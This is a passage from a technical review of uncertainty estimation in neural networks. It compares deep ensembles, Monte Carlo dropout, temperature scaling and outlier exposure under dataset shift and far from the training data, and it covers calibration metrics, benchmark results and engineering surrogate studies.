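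The same paper includes two text classifiers, which used recurrent networks instead of ReLU networks. When trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, both a single network and a deep ensemble had an FPR95 of 100% on unrelated sentences such as image captions. When trained to sort questions by type, the single network had an FPR95 of 96.3% and the ensemble 24.2%, so the members' disagreement detected most of the unrelated text. Outlier exposure reduced the FPR95 to zero in both tasks.

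Kristiadi and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving an ensemble an extra class for "none of these" and training it to put the added photographs there. The ensemble's average FPR95 fell from 32.3% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100.

But outlier exposure lowers confidence only near the kinds of images used in training. Meinke and Hein searched around noise images for inputs that receive high confidence, and every attempt succeeded against a network trained with outlier exposure. In a two-dimensional example from Kristiadi and colleagues, such a network was suitably uncertain around the data but overconfident further out. If the network has a "none" class, that class may win far along a ray, which would be a correct and clear warning, but training on nearby images does not guarantee that its score will rise fastest.

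## Benchmarks of ensembles and dropout under dataset shift

An unrelated image has no correct answer among a classifier's classes, but a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Researchers can therefore count how often a network classifies blurred photographs correctly and compare that rate with its confidence. Dataset shift is the general name for such changes between the training data and the data a model meets later. Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a benchmark of this kind by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

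### Data, methods and measures

The benchmark covers images, text and advertising data.

| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | Rotating the digits or sliding them sideways |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer residual network | 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at 5 strengths |
| ImageNet | 50-layer residual network | The same 80 combinations |
| Newsgroup posts on 10 topics | Recurrent network | Posts on 10 other topics |
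| Criteo, 37 million records of online adverts and whether users clicked | Three hidden layers | Replacing category values at random with a fixed probability |

On each dataset, Ovadia and colleagues compared a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of ten members. They also tested mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. For the image and advertising data, they ran at least 128 dropout passes per prediction.

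Three measures compare the predictions with the correct labels. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin b) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|.

A classifier that is 90% confident on every image but right on only 60% has a calibration error of 0.30. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer,

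Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 (best) to 2. The third measure is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p for the correct class.

A model gets its best expected Brier score and likelihood by reporting the true probabilities, but it can have a calibration error of zero without reporting them. For example, this happens when a classifier ignores the image and always reports how common each class is, which makes its predictions useless for telling images apart.

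### Results as the shift grows

Each cell below gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over all shifted versions of a test set. The upper quartile therefore shows how a method does on the versions where it performs poorly, which are mostly the strongly shifted ones.

| | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 |
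| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.243 / 0.425 / 0.747 | 0.227 / 0.392 / 0.670 | 0.215 / 0.349 / 0.633 | 0.165 / 0.299 / 0.572 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.553 / 0.733 / 0.914 | 0.551 / 0.726 / 0.899 | 0.577 / 0.754 / 0.922 | 0.503 / 0.667 / 0.835 |
| Criteo, calibration error | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
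| Criteo, Brier score | 0.353 / 0.385 / 0.409 | 0.355 / 0.391 / 0.416 | 0.350 / 0.373 / 0.393 | 0.336 / 0.366 / 0.395 |

Ensembles had the best Brier score almost everywhere, and the four methods rank in the same order by median likelihood as by median Brier score. Ensembles were better calibrated than the other methods mainly under strong shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its error then rose eightfold to 0.180, while the ensemble's reached 0.110. Temperature scaling sets its temperature on unshifted validation data and does not adjust it when the data change. On Criteo, temperature scaling made the plain network worse.

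Dropout matched or beat the ensemble in several comparisons. Its calibration error was lower on CIFAR-10 at the lower quartile and the median, on ImageNet at the lower quartile, and on Criteo at all three quartiles. On Criteo it also had the better Brier score once the shift replaced more than 60% of the category values.

However, better-calibrated methods did not always predict better. On ImageNet, dropout was much better calibrated than the plain network but had a worse Brier score and likelihood. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. That is true of calibration error, but not of Brier score or likelihood on ImageNet.

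There were some exceptions on the other datasets. On rotated and shifted digits, mean-field variational inference performed best, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. On text, only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about posts on the new topics, and last-layer dropout gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network. In another test, networks classified DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, mixed with sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

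Five members provided most of the gain, though larger ensembles, of up to 50, did slightly better. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 to check whether ensembles do better only because they are larger. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shift.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues got similar results from a smaller experiment in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the strongest corruptions. They included BatchEnsemble, which uses less computation and memory than a deep ensemble because its members share one weight matrix and differ only in factors that rescale its rows and columns.

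| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Disagreement (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.55 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.05 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.68 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 2.36 | 0.008 |

Dropout was as accurate as the ensemble but more overconfident, and its passes disagreed half as much as the ensemble's members did. The ensemble was still far from calibrated. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%, roughly 20 points above its accuracy. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and it performed much like a single network.

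### Why corrupted images do not test the limit along a ray

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so pixel values stay within their original range. Rotation mostly moves existing values to new places. Both change an image's direction as a vector of pixel values but hardly increase its length, so the shifted images lie near α = 1 on a new ray. The Criteo shift is also bounded, because each replacement category value still selects an entry from the network's fixed table.

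At α = 1, the intercepts and the finite size of the logits matter. Far along the ray, only the signs of the slopes do. Suppose that on the ray through a blurred image, the five members of a two-class ensemble have logit gaps

0.5α + c, with c = 1.5, 0.5, 0, −1 and −1.5.

For the blurred image itself, the gaps are 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The members split 3–2 and the ensemble's confidence is 0.58, which is reasonable for an image that is hard to make out. But all five slopes are positive, so the confidence exceeds 0.999 at α = 20 and tends to 1 as α grows. An ensemble like this could score best on a benchmark of blurred images and still be overconfident on scaled versions of the same images.

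The ideal confidence also differs between corrupted images and inputs far from the training data. If a network classifies 60% of corrupted images correctly, its average confidence on them should be 60%. Far from the data, users want confidence close to 1/K, an even spread over the K classes. A method can therefore score well under shift by lowering its confidence moderately, in step with its accuracy, even if its confidence far from the data never gets close to 1/K.

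### Comparing methods by equivalent ensemble size

The benchmark compared a single network with temperature scaling to an ensemble without it. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that a fair comparison uses the best temperature for each method. They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. To estimate it, they fit the temperature on one half of the test set, score the other half, and average over repeated random splits.

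Giving each method its best temperature removed much of the apparent benefit of dropout. On three of the network architectures tested, ordinary single networks then matched dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation in most cases.

Ashukha and colleagues then score each method by its deep ensemble equivalent, the smallest number of separately trained networks whose ensemble reaches the same calibrated log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, dropout with dozens of passes per image was equivalent to an ensemble of only a few networks. More passes soon stop helping, as one would expect if the dropout masks produce similar networks.

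Test-time augmentation, which takes even less compute, shows the network several randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, a single network with test-time augmentation came close to a deep ensemble with as many members as there were copies. Augmentation also improved the ensembles, but only after temperature scaling. Without scaling, it worsened their likelihood.

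The study also gives reasons to distrust calibration error for ranking methods. The measure's bias differs between models, and the rankings from a related version changed with the number of bins. The Brier scores in the shift benchmark avoid these problems. The study tested only unshifted images, so its equivalent sizes do not directly measure performance on corrupted ones.

### Calibrate the members or the average?

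In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahul Rahaman and Alexandre Thiery examined ensembles whose members are already well calibrated. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with the full training set.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
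| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble with one temperature after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Averaging harmed calibration when the members were already calibrated. Calibrated members that are right 70.8% of the time have an average confidence of 70.8%. The ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed this, and it falls lower when the members disagree. But the ensemble is right 78.4% of the time, so it must be underconfident by at least 7.6 points.

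One network with a fitted temperature had a calibration error of 0.021, lower than that of any ensemble, so calibration alone is a weak reason to build an ensemble here. The ensemble's accuracy and likelihood were still clearly better than the calibrated network's.

An ensemble can also be worse calibrated than its members on corrupted images. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On test images with added noise, single networks had a calibration error of 0.066, while the ensemble had an error of 0.151, although its accuracy was 5 points higher. Fitting one temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's error to 0.017. Mixup and the small training set make this an unusual case.

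Later work also supports temperature scaling of the ensemble as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that a shared temperature chosen for the whole ensemble works about as well when applied before averaging the members' predictions as after. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that well-calibrated members formed an underconfident ensemble in El Niño forecasts, and that temperature scaling of the ensemble corrected the underconfidence.

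This remedy can raise confidence far from the data. A temperature T applied after averaging replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The best temperature in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments was below 1, and such temperatures make predictions sharper. With T = 0.5, a 4–1 split between two classes gives a limiting confidence of 0.94 instead of 0.80. A temperature that suits images near the training data therefore reduces how much disagreement along a ray lowers the ensemble's confidence.

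The study offers weak evidence of the same tension among ordinary test images. For ensembles trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, entropy rose with a test image's distance from the training set, measured in another network's features. But accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the ensembles became more overconfident with distance.

### One larger network instead of an ensemble

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation as one network, and the same computation could go into a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared the two options on corrupted images and on newly collected test sets, where networks usually make more mistakes than on the original test sets.

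They first asked whether members disagree more on shifted data than their individual uncertainty would suggest. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σ pₖ², then

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + variance between members.

As expected, the variance among the members' predictions was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted data, with differences that were either at most a few per cent or not statistically significant. By contrast, exact Bayesian inference in a simpler model showed extra variance on shifted inputs. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ensemble's disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

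This regularity cannot hold along every ray. Far along a ray, each member's own uncertainty tends to zero, but if five members split 4–1, the variance stays at 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. On ordinary photographs, when all members are nearly certain, they usually agree. If this also held far from the data, their votes would be nearly unanimous and the ensemble would be overconfident.

The second experiment matched an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected in the same way. They also tended to improve on the same images. Their per-image reductions in Brier score, relative to a single small network, had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about the same as two equally good ensembles would have.

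The third experiment used a much larger collection of existing networks, 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among single networks, the relationship between accuracy on the ordinary test set and accuracy on a shifted one is nearly linear. Ensembles fell on the same line. Ordinary ensembles, ensembles of mixed architectures and Monte Carlo dropout did no better under shift than their ordinary accuracy predicted. The result was the same for likelihood, Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. The usual calibration error was not useful for this test because a network's value on ordinary data hardly predicted its value under shift.

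Ovadia and colleagues found that wider networks were no better under shift, but they doubled the width of a network without matching its performance to the ensemble's. Abe and colleagues compared models that already performed equally well on ordinary data, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with the earlier finding. They accept that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to find, and that ensembling is a reliable way to improve on a given network.

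The larger network matches the ensemble on shifted images but not on inputs far from the training data. There, disagreement among the ensemble's members can keep its confidence below 1, but nothing limits the larger network's confidence.

### Do ensembles work in a different way?

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute the idea that ensembling is equivalent to enlarging a network. They trained 100 copies of each of ten networks on each of three image collections, 3,000 networks in all. The copies gave different probabilities on individual images, but their probabilities for the correct class had almost the same distribution over the whole test set, which they call distributional equivalence.

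Consider only the correct class's part of the Brier score, (1 − p)². For M independently trained members, its expected value is

score of an unlimited ensemble + (average variance between members) / M.

Adding members reduces the second term but not the first. Five members remove 80% of the difference between one network and an unlimited ensemble, ten remove 90% and fifty remove 98%. The formula holds for any set of inputs, so it also explains why Ovadia and colleagues got most of their gain from five members. Enlarging each network, by contrast, changes the probability it gives the correct class.

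Two trained networks are enough to estimate how much adding more would help. Suppose they give the correct class an average probability of 0.80, the squares of these probabilities average 0.75, and the products of the two networks' probabilities average 0.70. The mean squared difference between the correct class's probability and 1 is then 0.75 − 1.60 + 1 = 0.15 for one network, 0.70 − 1.60 + 1 = 0.10 for an infinitely large ensemble, and 0.11 for an ensemble of five.

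Wang and Wang also object to explanations based on Jensen's inequality, which guarantees only that an ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss. They say this average has no practical meaning because a useful ensemble must beat its best member. But if all members have the same distribution of predictions, they also have the same loss, so their average loss equals the best member's loss. Their theorem then follows from the inequality they criticise, but they add evidence that the members really are that similar.

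Wang and Wang's argument is about how the two methods improve predictions, while Abe and colleagues compare how good the predictions are. Both can be right, because different mechanisms can produce equal scores. Wang and Wang used only ordinary test sets, so their experiments are not evidence against the findings about dataset shift.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work that disputes this more directly. Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although the two performed similarly on ordinary data. A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with matched numbers of training steps. But the review also cites a 2026 study by Mandal and colleagues, in which training each member better helped more than adding members. Whether a larger network can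 replace an ensemble under shift probably depends on the data and on how the networks learn their features.

Many developers no longer train networks from scratch, which changes the choice of method again. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to end up in the same low-loss region, so they lack the diversity that makes an ensemble worthwhile. It also describes deep ensembles as averaging logits, which would remove any limit on the ensemble's confidence as inputs move far along a ray.

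### Surveys and engineering tests in 2026

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty. But they also place some methods that need much less computation in the top group for detecting OOD inputs. These methods use a single network and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The ratings are qualitative judgements across many studies rather than results of a common test.

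Two recent comparisons come from engineering, where networks called surrogates approximate slow physics simulations. Surrogates predict continuous quantities, so the spread of their predictions can be used directly as the uncertainty estimate. Both studies used dropout with learned rates and closely related transformer networks, but the methods ranked differently in each.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks on 85 simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam. The simulations differed only in the thickness of two parts. The networks then had to predict how far one point on the beam moves over 101 time steps in five further crashes. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

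| | Monte Carlo dropout | Ten-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps within the interval | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the interval | 13.8 mm | 7.7 mm |
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident. Nine of its members had nearly identical errors of about 2.5%, while one trained poorly and reached 6.7%. In one crash, the members agreed so closely that the interval was only 2.4 mm wide, and it contained the true value 5% of the time. They were all wrong in the same direction, so measuring their disagreement could not detect the error. The ensemble's error in the table is the average over its members, so the error of the averaged prediction may be lower.

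Dropout's intervals were too wide, since their 100% coverage was above the target. The evidence is also limited because the 101 time steps of each crash are closely related, so there are effectively only five test cases. Three of the five have a part between 2.62 and 2.79 mm thick, above the stated maximum of 2.6 mm, so it is unclear whether they lie within the training range.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, studied a deliberate shift on a larger scale. They trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of 3,252 fastbacks (cars with sloping rears), then tested them on notchbacks and estate cars. Dropout used 20 forward passes, and the ensemble had five members. They evaluated the prediction intervals both before and after rescaling them on 100 other fastbacks.

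| | Monte Carlo dropout | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Values within the 95% interval, fastbacks, before rescaling | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, after rescaling | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Values within the 95% interval, estate cars, after rescaling | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Relative pressure error, estate cars | 0.244 | 0.280 |
| AUROC for telling notchbacks from fastbacks | 0.451 | 0.562 |
| AUROC for telling estate cars from fastbacks | 0.650 | 0.883 |

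In the car results, dropout was more overconfident than the ensemble before rescaling. This is consistent with Chavare's earlier suggestion that more varied shapes might make ensemble members disagree more. The car results also show that one scale factor can correct most of the error in either method's intervals, but the crash comparison did not include this step. The ensemble was much better at recognising estate cars, but dropout predicted their pressure and drag more accurately.

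Neither method reliably detected the smaller shift to notchbacks. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher than on fastbacks, but its uncertainty was only 11% higher. Dropout's error was 18% higher and its uncertainty 3% higher. Tangsali and colleagues point out that rescaling cannot correct this mismatch, because it multiplies the uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor.
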